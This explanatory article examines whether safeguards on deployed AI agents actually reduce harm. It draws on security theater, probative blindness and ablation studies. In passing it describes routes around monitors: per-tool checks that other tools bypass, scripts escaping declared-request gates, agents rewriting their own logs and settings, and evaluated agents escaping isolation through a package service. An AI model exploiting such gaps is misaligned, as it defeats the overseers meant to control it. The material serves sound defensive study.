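# Telling load-bearing safeguards from decorative ones in deployed AI agents

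## What safeguards on AI agents are and what it means for one to work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, send messages, change files or look things up in a company's records. A mistaken or manipulated agent can do damage with those tools, so the companies that build and sell agents add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop, limit or reveal unwanted actions. Common ones are written rules, classifiers, lists of permitted actions, requests for a person's approval, restricted computing environments and monitors. A safeguard is load-bearing if removing it would make some stated harm measurably more likely, and decorative if the harm would be just as likely without it. Decorative safeguards are close to what security writers call security theater. The two kinds can look identical in ordinary use, because the agent may do no damage with either in place.

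### An agent, its harness and its tools

An airline might put an agent on its help page. The agent may look up answers about baggage, refunds and a customer's own flight, but it must not change bookings. Its language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot change a booking by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. When a customer asks whether a cello can travel in the cabin, the harness sends the model the question, the airline's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to search the baggage rules. The harness recognises the request, runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then writes an answer or asks for another tool.

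*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something in the outside world. The airline's agent needs only retrieval tools, but the booking system behind it may well offer both kinds, because the airline's staff use the same system to rebook passengers.

### Where the safeguards sit

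Some safeguards work through the model. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests, and the airline can put a rule against changing bookings into the instructions that go out with every question. Both make the unwanted action less likely, but neither rules it out. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks and found that replacing the model GPT-4o with the later GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. They also noted that an airline agent in the benchmark could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against it was only in the instructions and no code enforced it.

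Other safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier is a program trained to flag certain kinds of text, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a document. A second language model can act as a judge, reading each action the agent proposes and deciding whether it is acceptable. According to *Tether* (2026), many commercial harnesses have such a judge review commands before they run. The airline's judge would see a request to cancel a booking next to a question about cellos, and would ideally refuse the cancellation. Since the judge is itself a language model, its ruling is also probabilistic.

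Around the model sit safeguards made of ordinary code. A permission list names the tools that the agent may use, and the airline's simplest measure is to leave the booking-change tool off it. A policy gate is software that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action before it runs. Hong and colleagues catalogue six kinds of check that code can make, all of which fit an airline:

- compare the customer's identity with the name on the ticket before acting on it
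- reject any output that is neither a valid tool request nor a message to the customer
- block every other tool until the customer has logged in
- keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent
- have code, and not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation
- show a fixed summary afterwards in place of one that the model writes

Code could enforce 74% of the rules examined from three benchmarks, and 95% of those enforceable rules needed only simple checks. A language model had drafted one of the three sets of rules. A sandbox works at a lower level, limiting which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. The same limits apply to any program the agent writes.

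In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advised designers to list what is allowed and refuse everything else, including anything nobody thought of. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains. A denylist, which names forbidden actions and allows the rest, tends to fail by allowing access it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

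The last group of safeguards acts after the model proposes an action. An approval prompt lets a person accept or refuse the action, a monitor checks the run for signs of trouble, and a log records what happened. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts wear people down and that many users lack the knowledge to judge what they are approving. Logs don't directly prevent anything, but a reliable one can limit the consequences. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will find the damage. They doubted that computers could often match it, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. Their doubt applies to agents too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that two of three coding agents, running with permission checks off, could rewrite the record of their own session.

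### Load as a difference between two rates

Whether a safeguard carries load is a counterfactual question. It compares two situations, one with the safeguard and one without, in which everything else stays the same. Let $p_0$ be the rate of a stated harm without the safeguard and $p_1$ the rate with it. The absolute effect is

$$p_0 - p_1$$

and the relative effect is

$$1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The absolute effect is the drop in harm as a share of all cases, and the relative effect is the drop as a share of the harm that occurred without the safeguard. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of the same name on a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without the monitor and 2.7% with it, an absolute effect of 44.3 percentage points and a relative effect of 94%. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports a much weaker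 result for a check on the agent's text alone. Unsafe tool use fell from 10.6% of runs to 8.1%, an absolute effect of 2.5 points and a relative effect of 24%. The p-value was 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so it remains unclear whether the check had any effect.

Relative and absolute effects differ most when the harm is rare. A safeguard that cuts the rate of a mishap from one run in a thousand to one in ten thousand has a relative effect of 90% and an absolute effect of 0.09 percentage points. Whether that reduction is worth having depends on how bad the mishap is and how many runs there are.

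It also matters which event the rates count. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which studies agents that act in a physical setting, separately measures how often a guardrail fails to step in and how often a hazard then occurs. The hazard rate is typically lower, because an agent that accepts a malicious instruction may still fail to carry it out. So a guardrail's detection rate doesn't measure its effect on harm. Counting only completed harm is also misleading, because it can make a model look more restrained than it is. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one model under one kind of pressure attempted violations at a rate of 82% and completed them at a rate of 41%. Enforcement outside the model accounted for the gap.

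The baseline includes whatever other safeguards stay in place. Suppose the airline gives its agent a login that can only read bookings and also installs a gate that refuses every change. Either is enough to prevent the harm, so each looks decorative when it alone is removed. Only removing both shows that together they prevent the harm.

A safeguard's effect can also be negative. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers judged how its guardrails affected each of 300 runs, with a separate category for abnormal behaviour that the guardrails introduced. Kim and colleagues describe how a filter that strips suspicious text can cause harm by also stripping safety instructions that a later safeguard relies on. A safeguard that blocked everything would score a perfect relative effect, so neither figure means much without a count of false blocks, the legitimate actions that the safeguard stops.

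### Accidents and attackers

The rates depend on what the safeguard has to withstand. A threat model specifies who or what might cause the harm, what they know and what they can do. The mildest threat model for the airline has no adversary. A customer asks what a later flight would cost, and the model misreads the question and rebooks them. Kim and colleagues sort adversaries by their access. An external adversary cannot talk to the agent but can plant text in a web page or document that the agent will read. A user-level adversary types to the agent directly. An internal adversary has gained access to the model or its memory. The model itself may also work against its restrictions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted whatever the cause of its bad actions.

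The same rule can face several of these at once. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. Both an honest mistake and a fraud can break that rule, and its wording doesn't show which of them the enforcement can withstand.

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, found that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were there "to contain accidents or errors". The report recommended that anyone building a secure system start by defining the threats. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly wrote that a system's many features for preventing mistakes may ensure that any breach is deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim they provide security.

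A safeguard that protects against accidents may not protect against attackers. Suppose a filter catches 99 of every 100 harmful requests. Customers who make harmful requests by accident don't adapt to the filter, so it removes 99% of the accidental harm. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred tries would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and five hundred tries with probability above 99%. An attacker who works out which requests get through needs only one try, so the filter's relative effect against that attacker is close to zero.

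### Four questions that pass for one

A company that says it has a safeguard may be making any of four separate claims: that the safeguard exists, that every relevant action passes through it, that it decides correctly, or that neither the agent nor outsiders can change or bypass it.

Showing that a safeguard exists is the easiest step but establishes the least. Li and colleagues point out that the safeguard keeping an agent inside its working folder may be code or a sentence in its instructions. A list of product features would look the same either way.

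Coverage fails in less obvious ways. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the agent's whole process, so an action refused by one tool could still be carried out through another. Hempel and colleagues point out that a gate that inspects tool requests can check only the actions the agent declares, so a script that the agent writes and runs can do things that were not in any request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains a real incident as a failure of coverage. Agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restrictions covered direct network connections but not a shared software-package service, which could make outside requests on the agents' behalf.

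Coverage and correctness are independent, and the design of KAIROS keeps them separate. The monitor sits at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. If the virtual machine is sound, Hempel and colleagues can promise that every outside effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that no refused effect gets out, even if the agent is fully hostile. They do not promise that the monitor will release the right effects. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy gate that can follow its rule for looking up an address exactly and still approve the wrong one because someone has corrupted the directory. The person who writes the policy can also get it wrong. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in them dealt with errors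 in the policy itself.

*Agenra* requires the gate, and the path from the gate to the tools, to be safe from tampering. Deployed products do not always meet this condition. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents with permission checks off and found that each could write to its own settings file, though the tests did not show that the product would then adopt the new settings.

A rough formula combines coverage and correctness. If a share $m$ of the harmful actions passes through the safeguard, and the safeguard stops a share $d$ of those, then $p_1 = p_0(1 - md)$ and the relative effect is $md$, provided that the agent does not carry out a blocked action by another route. A judge that stops 95% of the harmful actions it checks, but checks only 60% of them, removes 57% of the harm. That figure holds for accidents but not for an attacker who knows of an uncovered route, because the attacker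 will use that route and $m$ will drop to zero.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for components that enforce security rules since Anderson's report. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it, so the threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account. The report proposed building on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt a program makes to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user is authorised to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it on every attempt. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

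The panel then compared a Honeywell operating system of the day with the standard. A hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while most of its supervisor program ran, even when the supervisor was acting for a user. So the check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism did not help, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

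Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check for authority on every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. They also explain that small size is especially important for protection mechanisms, because an error that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, which seldom includes attempts on improper paths. A broken safeguard can therefore stay in service for years. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege, the rule of granting only the access that a job needs, had become a staple of practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

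Li and colleagues graded kinds of agent safeguard against Anderson's requirements. Some of their grades were:

| Safeguard | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the written instructions | no | no | no |
| Training to rank instructions by their source | partly | no | no |
| Code that intercepts tool calls | yes | yes | partly |
| Formally specified policy enforcement | yes | yes | yes |
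| Sandbox | yes | yes | yes |

Written rules fail because they reach the model in the same stream of text as the material they are meant to govern, and hostile text in that stream can override them. The grades for external safeguards describe what this type of mechanism can achieve, but a particular product gets a "yes" only for the routes it covers.

Policy gates can now be verified. The core of *Agenra* consists of functions with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, though users must still trust the compiler and the software that runs it. *Tether* applies the same approach to agents that work at a command line.

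Classifiers and model-based judges cannot be proven correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls them probabilistic reference monitors and objects that no formal specification exists of what they should allow, so there is nothing to check them against. They also read text that the agent, or someone who has manipulated it, may have written. A harness can still call them on every action, and it can be built to refuse when they break down. When Li and colleagues fed five kinds of failed reply to the model-based reviewers in two products, both blocked the action every time. Mixed designs have part of the same problem. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that programs make to the operating system, which is classical mediation, but a language model decides the requests that a preset profile does not cover. The system then stores each answer for the rest of the run and may extend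 a permission to everything below a given folder. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about remembered decisions even when the original decision was sound.

A probabilistic safeguard can still be load-bearing. Anderson's requirements concern what a component can guarantee, whereas load is a difference between rates, which can be large even when the component guarantees nothing. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues against relying on the model, grants that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. For some rules, there is no clear alternative to a probabilistic safeguard. About a quarter of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined resisted enforcement in code, including keeping a neutral tone, not inventing facts, and not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

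A judge can also be useful because it lets an agent keep doing its job under a strict gate, even when it adds no measurable protection. Hempel and colleagues tested a version of their monitor that refused anything the policy didn't clearly allow. It stopped attacks about as well as the full version, in which a language model decided the uncertain cases, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1% under the full version.

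A gate can also satisfy all three of Anderson's requirements without being load-bearing. *Agenra* acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce rules missing from the policy. If the airline's policy forbids cancellations but has no rule about date changes, a fully verified gate will let every date change through.

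## Research on security and safety measures that only appear to work

Long before AI agents existed, security writers and industrial safety researchers studied measures that reassure people without protecting them. Their cases include airport checkpoints, aircraft batteries and an oil well, and the failures happened in organisations with many safeguards and checks.

### Security theater and its defence

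In *The Psychology of Security* (2007), which draws on his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes the reality of security from the feeling of it. The reality depends on how likely the risks are and how well the countermeasures work. The feeling is a person's reaction to those risks and countermeasures, and either the reality or the feeling can exist without the other. Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures designed mainly to make people feel secure. He usually condemns them because politicians and companies can use them in place of the hard work of protecting people.

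*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some measures that do more to reassure people than to protect them. In a maternity ward, Schneier noticed that every baby wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag, which set off an alarm if the baby passed through the ward's doors. The United States had recorded about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so the risk to any one baby was about 1 in 375,000, compared with an infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to reassure mothers, whose babies often had to leave the room for tests. He defended them because they were cheap and brought an exaggerated fear closer to the real risk. He made a similar case for the tamper-resistant packaging introduced after some well-known poisonings, although a syringe can get through the seal.

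His numbers show that abduction was rare, but they don't measure whether the bracelets worked. An alarm on the door might stop most of the few abductors who try, which would make the bracelets load-bearing. Even then, they could lower the absolute risk by no more than about 0.0003 percentage points, because that was the whole risk.

The defence also relies on the mother's behaviour. Her baby was already safe, and feeling calmer did not lead her to do anything that put the baby at risk. The user of an AI agent is in a different position, because a user who trusts a safeguard may give the agent more tools or stop checking its work. Suppose the agent takes $N_0$ unsupervised actions without the safeguard and $N_1$ with it, and the rates of harm per action are $p_0$ and $p_1$. The safeguard then increases the total harm whenever

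$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} > \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

If a safeguard halves the rate of harm per action but leads its user to allow three times as many actions, total harm rises by 50%. A decorative safeguard doesn't change the rate, so any extra access the user allows because of it increases total harm.

Schneier's defence can still apply to people who don't decide what an agent can access. A notice about safety checks on an airline's help page may reassure a nervous customer, and it does no harm if the agent can only read bookings. But the same notice could mislead the manager who decides whether the agent should also be able to change them.

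How much people let their guard down around AI is an open question. Abouzahra's *The Mirage of Safety* (2026) proposes experiments on what he calls the AI guard-down effect, in which a tool's ease of use discourages careful thought. The experiments would cover sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using AI tools at work without permission.

### The airport tests of 2015

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, quotes the report and adds that the government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. The detection rate was about 4%. If the tests were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, which is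 low even at the upper end.

The official account contains no such figure, because the results were classified. John Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, called them "disappointing and troubling" in *TSA*, a statement to a congressional committee that November. His office had run the tests at eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners, and the results were consistent across them. Roth said the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training, not the specialist "Red Teams" the press had described. That makes the results worse, since a real attacker might prepare more carefully. The auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found failures of technology, procedure and people, as well as some missing layers of security.

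Roth also described earlier tests of checked-baggage screening. In 2014 his office found that it had not improved since 2009, despite an investment of more than $550 million. He also criticised a programme that trained officers to spot suspicious behaviour, which had cost about $878 million over six years without ever having convincing evidence that it worked. The TSA could not show that the programme was cost-effective, and the Government Accountability Office analysed more than 400 studies and concluded that the behavioural signs might not identify dangerous people.

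The checkpoint tests measured how often screeners caught people who tried to get something past them, but not how many people the checkpoints deterred from trying. Schneier had argued in 2008 that screeners need not catch every weapon, because they call the police when they find one, and no terrorist would base a plot on a step that carried a decent chance of arrest. He thought a 95% failure rate was bad because an attacker could rely on it when planning. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, however, so even a checkpoint that finds almost nothing may deter them until its failure rate becomes known. The tests also did not measure how often screeners find a pocketknife that a traveller has forgotten and made no effort to hide.

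Deterrence protects AI agents less than it protects airports. Someone who plants a hostile instruction in a web page rarely risks arrest when it fails, and can try again the next day. Deterrence also doesn't prevent a model's own mistakes, such as misreading a question and rebooking the wrong flight. The detection rate therefore matters more for most agent safeguards than it does for airport security.

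Roth supported a plan to repair the technology, staffing and procedures at airport checkpoints together. He argued that intelligence could not easily replace checkpoints, since 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 had been unknown to the intelligence agencies.

### Probative blindness

Many organisations test their safeguards but learn nothing from the tests. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) distinguishes three roles that safety work can play. *Ensurance* makes a system safer directly, for example by adding a second, different way to perform a safety function. *Assessment* improves knowledge about how safe the system is. *Assurance* demonstrates safety, often to people who had no part in the other work. For an AI agent, sandboxing is ensurance, measuring how often the agent escapes the sandbox is assessment, and showing the figures to a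 customer is assurance. One activity can play several roles, and regulators tend to assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger.

Where that assumption fails, Rae and Alexander speak of probative blindness. They define it as a property of an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. It has three elements:

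- a specific safety activity, carried out at a particular time
- an intention or belief that the activity provides new information about safety
- no change in the organisation's beliefs about safety as a result

Whether a measure is blind depends partly on what the main decision-makers believe it can reveal. A poster campaign is not blind, because nobody expects it to reveal anything, and neither is a test that nobody ran. A technique can't be blind in general, because the same method may reveal a great deal when one team uses it and nothing when another does.

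Taken literally, the third element is too broad, because a good test of a safe system also leaves a confident organisation as confident as before. Rae and Alexander deliberately left correctness out of the definition, because people can usually tell only in hindsight whether a belief about safety was correct. In their case studies, they also required the accident record to link the activity to a cause of the accident. In every case they counted, therefore, a real problem had been missed or explained away.

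The researchers studied four accidents, chosen because existing accounts treated beliefs about safety as a significant factor. For each accident, they listed every safety activity mentioned in the official report and supporting documents, such as interview transcripts and earlier safety analyses. They then considered four alternative explanations for each activity: nobody had performed it, it had changed people's beliefs but not led to effective action, nobody had meant it to reveal anything, or it had no bearing on the accident. They classed an activity as probatively blind only if none of these explanations fitted.

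The Boeing 787 had two battery failures in January 2013. Years earlier, the battery's manufacturer had driven a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that the damage would not spread to other cells, although the test did not use the battery's maximum operating temperature or its final design. A supplier based its risk analysis on the manufacturer's conclusion, Boeing relied on the supplier's analysis, and the aviation regulator reviewed and accepted the result. The assessment put the chance of a cell venting with smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures occurred within the first 52,000 flight hours. The manufacturer also scanned every battery for defects and rejected fewer than 1% of them, but investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show the debris and wrinkles it was meant to find.

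Checks on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig detected the problem, but the crew misinterpreted the results. In April 2010 they tested the cement that sealed the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe, where any rise would indicate a leak. The pressure rose repeatedly. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", meaning external pressure on the pipe, and repeated the test on a different line. They accepted the steady low pressure there as a pass, although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. The well blew out, killing 11 people. Three laboratory tests had already found the cement mixture unstable, and each time the people responsible blamed the test. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating a test until it gives the desired result.

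The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Before an earlier flight, a review had estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing that piece of foam. While *Columbia* was in orbit, a modelling tool predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought the tool overstated damage and lowered its estimate. They were still worried, but most of that worry had been lost by the time the managers received the analysis.

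The last case was an Australian home insulation programme in which four installers died in 2009 and 2010. Training and the danger of electrocution came up in early discussions. After a series of risk workshops, the final risk register left out training and workplace safety, and the project team knew less about the danger than before the workshops.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this kind of failure:

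- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- Compliance with a standard has replaced safety as the aim.
- Success means finding no problems.
- Managers want certainty and an end to the matter.
- The team lacks the skill or information to do the analysis properly.
- The people doing safety work are cut off from those who design or run the system.
- Nobody has the time, money or standing to act on bad news.

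Rae and Alexander offer these as cautious hypotheses. All four cases ended in accidents or serious incidents, so the study cannot show how often blind checks precede an accident or how common they are where nothing goes wrong. It also cannot show that the seven conditions are rarer in safer organisations, and Rae and Alexander suspect that they are widespread. Their method assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because a record of actions alone cannot distinguish an honest mistake from negligence. They also took the causal claims in the accident reports at face value, although the investigators who wrote the reports knew the outcome. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad later called accidents the most interesting and least useful things for safety researchers to study, and committed themselves to observing ordinary work instead, in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*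 (2020). Rae and Alexander suggest asking how often checks in ordinary use lead to a significant change in a system's design or operation.

### Clutter and the Nimrod safety case

Rae also helped to introduce the idea of safety clutter in 2018. WorkSafe Queensland's talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* describes it as safety work that accumulates and persists without contributing to operational safety. Clutter builds up when organisations duplicate safety activities, apply them too generally or specify them in too much detail, and adding such work is easier than removing it. Unlike a probatively blind check, clutter need not fool anyone, since workers may fill in a form they know is useless. It takes up their time and makes them cynical, and that cynicism can spread to the forms that matter.

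Removing safeguards that seem redundant can also be dangerous. If one team at the airline removes the agent's read-only login because the gate already blocks booking changes, and another team removes the gate because the login already prevents them, the agent will be able to change bookings.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes what is probably the best-known example of safety work that turned into paperwork. Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, a London Review of Books blog post from November 2009, the safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers.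 Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the review's author, Haddon-Cave (2017), explained what had gone wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods had no part in it, and few of them knew the document existed. It left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230, and the officials concerned signed it off during a slide presentation. He found that people writing military safety cases generally tended to argue that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and that auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance. An earlier inquiry into a rail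 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard the same complaint about auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was actually happening.

Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable, and recommended keeping them under the name "risk cases". Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion, but agreed that a team's intentions affect what it finds. Rae and colleagues found almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, despite two decades of academic discussion and wide use in industry.

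### A check that could have come out badly

A passed check is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) traces a more general version of this principle to two philosophers of science. Karl Popper wanted scientists to expose their claims to tests that could refute them. Deborah Mayo developed the idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have found any flaw.

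Probability theory shows how much a pass is worth. For a safeguard that is either sound or broken,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{broken}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{broken})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{broken})}.$$

Suppose a buyer thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be sound or broken, and every sound safeguard passes the check. If 95% of broken safeguards also pass, a pass raises the buyer's confidence that the safeguard is sound from 50% to only 51%. If 10% of broken ones pass, that confidence rises to 91%.

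The accident cases make the condition stricter in two ways. First, a check must be able to fail because of the particular flaw that matters. The Boeing battery scans could give bad results, and occasionally did, but not because of the defects that mattered. Second, estimates of the chance that a broken system passes must account for what people do after a bad result. The Deepwater Horizon tests responded to the right flaw, but the crew reinterpreted the result. If a broken safeguard has a 20% chance of passing each test, and its testers run up to three tests and stop at the first pass, it will pass 49% of the time.

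This criterion applies to the evidence about a safeguard and does not determine whether the safeguard works. An untested sandbox may be preventing a great deal of harm, but its owner has no good reason to claim that it is.

### The same ideas applied to AI

Some recent academic work applies these ideas to AI, most directly to red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws on research by Feffer and colleagues to argue that red teaming can become security theater. Developers can adjust the exercise to suit different threat models, the results depend heavily on who carries it out, and a company can point to it whenever the public is worried. These are good reasons not to treat a failure to find weaknesses as proof that none exist. They matter much less when an attack succeeds, since that demonstrates a weakness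 however the exercise was set up.

Safety tests can also fail to cover everything they should. Google DeepMind has argued that its models lack the abilities needed to deceive their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind divided one of these abilities, a model's awareness of its own situation, into three components without arguing that its tests covered them all. A model that was strong only in an untested component might pass.

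*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments on whether human oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the person in charge has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much. An airline whose AI agent handles cancellations could truthfully tick both boxes even if its staff never noticed a wrong cancellation in time to press the button. An experimenter could plant wrong cancellations among the ordinary ones and count how many the staff stopped.

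*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control while weakening it. It argues that reviewers under organisational pressure drift from scrutinising the system's output to confirming it. Its remedies include a minimum budget for reviewing safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, and concrete failure thresholds at which the organisation must halt a release or withdraw a system. Such thresholds would have made the result of the Deepwater Horizon crew's final pressure test harder to explain away. Rae and Alexander judged that the test would not have passed if its own criteria had been strictly applied.

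## Experiments that run an agent with and without a safeguard

The most direct way to find out whether a safeguard is load-bearing is to remove it and see what changes. In such an experiment, called an ablation, researchers give the same agent the same tasks with and without the safeguard, then compare the rates of harm. Several groups published ablations in 2026, and the effects they measured range from almost no protection to almost complete protection.

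### What to hold fixed and what to count

These experiments need to keep everything except the safeguard the same. *AgentGuard*, which tested written rules for a coding agent, started every run in a fresh container with the same copy of a software project, so no files or conversation carried over. Because a language model's behavior varies from one run to the next, the agent attempted each task three times in each condition.

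The model is harder to hold fixed, because it usually runs on its provider's servers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of Claude Opus and found that a different version had answered 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only trace of the switch was a field saved with each call.

Researchers need to count completed tasks and false blocks as well as harm, because otherwise a safeguard that refused everything would get a perfect score. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) therefore paired their attacks with harmless versions of the same tasks and measured how often the agent finished them. Completion rates can still miss some false blocks, because an agent that is wrongly blocked may find another way to do the task.

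One of the model-based judges that Yang tested referred 47 of 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. The judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. Which figure is right depends on whether a competent reviewer is there to answer.

### Recording violations without blocking them

Hong and colleagues tested rules enforced by code on 50 airline tasks, 100 tasks for an in-car voice assistant and 300 tasks involving medical records. By their count, code can enforce 74% of the rules overall, but the share varies widely: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. They built checks for 23 of those 34 medical rules. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, and the benchmark already enforced the last one.

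To count violations by an unprotected agent, the researchers ran the checks in a record-only condition, which logged every action the checks would have stopped but let it go ahead. Some checks needed information that wasn't in the ordinary tool request, such as the identity of the customer who wanted a cancellation. Asking the agent for it might have changed what the agent did next, so the researchers paused the run, went back to the moment before the request, had the agent repeat the request with the extra information, and resumed from the original request. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information, and as unknown if it didn't repeat the same request within five retries. Unknown runs made up 10% of the airline runs with GPT-5.

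| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, checks only recording | Task success, checks only recording | Task success, checks enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

On 50 extra medical tasks, in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, the violation rate was 62%.

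When the checks are enforced, the violation rate is zero by design, because the same code defines a violation and blocks it. If that code implemented a rule incorrectly, the error would not show up in either condition. The in-car benchmark offers some outside evidence. Its own score for following the policy, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

Task success is also measured independently of the checks. It went up in all four comparisons, although the airline gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 1.00). Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals help because the agent can see from the error message which rule it broke and try something else. The results are good evidence that the checks don't interfere with the agent's work. It is less certain how much harm the checks prevent, since an agent that skips a confirmation for a change the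 customer wanted has broken a rule without hurting anyone.

### Small effects

Most of the measured effects are less clear-cut. *RAIL Guard* tested four models on 400 scenarios involving tools, for 1,600 runs per condition. The fullest version of the safeguard reviews each tool request before it runs and asks the agent to revise its plan after a block. It raised the share of safe runs from 89.4% to 92.9%. This is a gain of only 3.5 percentage points, but it cut unsafe runs by 33%, from 10.6% to 7.1%. The p-value was 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

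However, the percentages seem to cover fewer than 1,600 runs. Each model's unsafe rate corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 250, which would make 1,000 runs per condition, with 106 unsafe runs before and 71 after. The p-values also fit that total. If that total is right and the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the absolute effect is roughly 1 to 6 percentage points.

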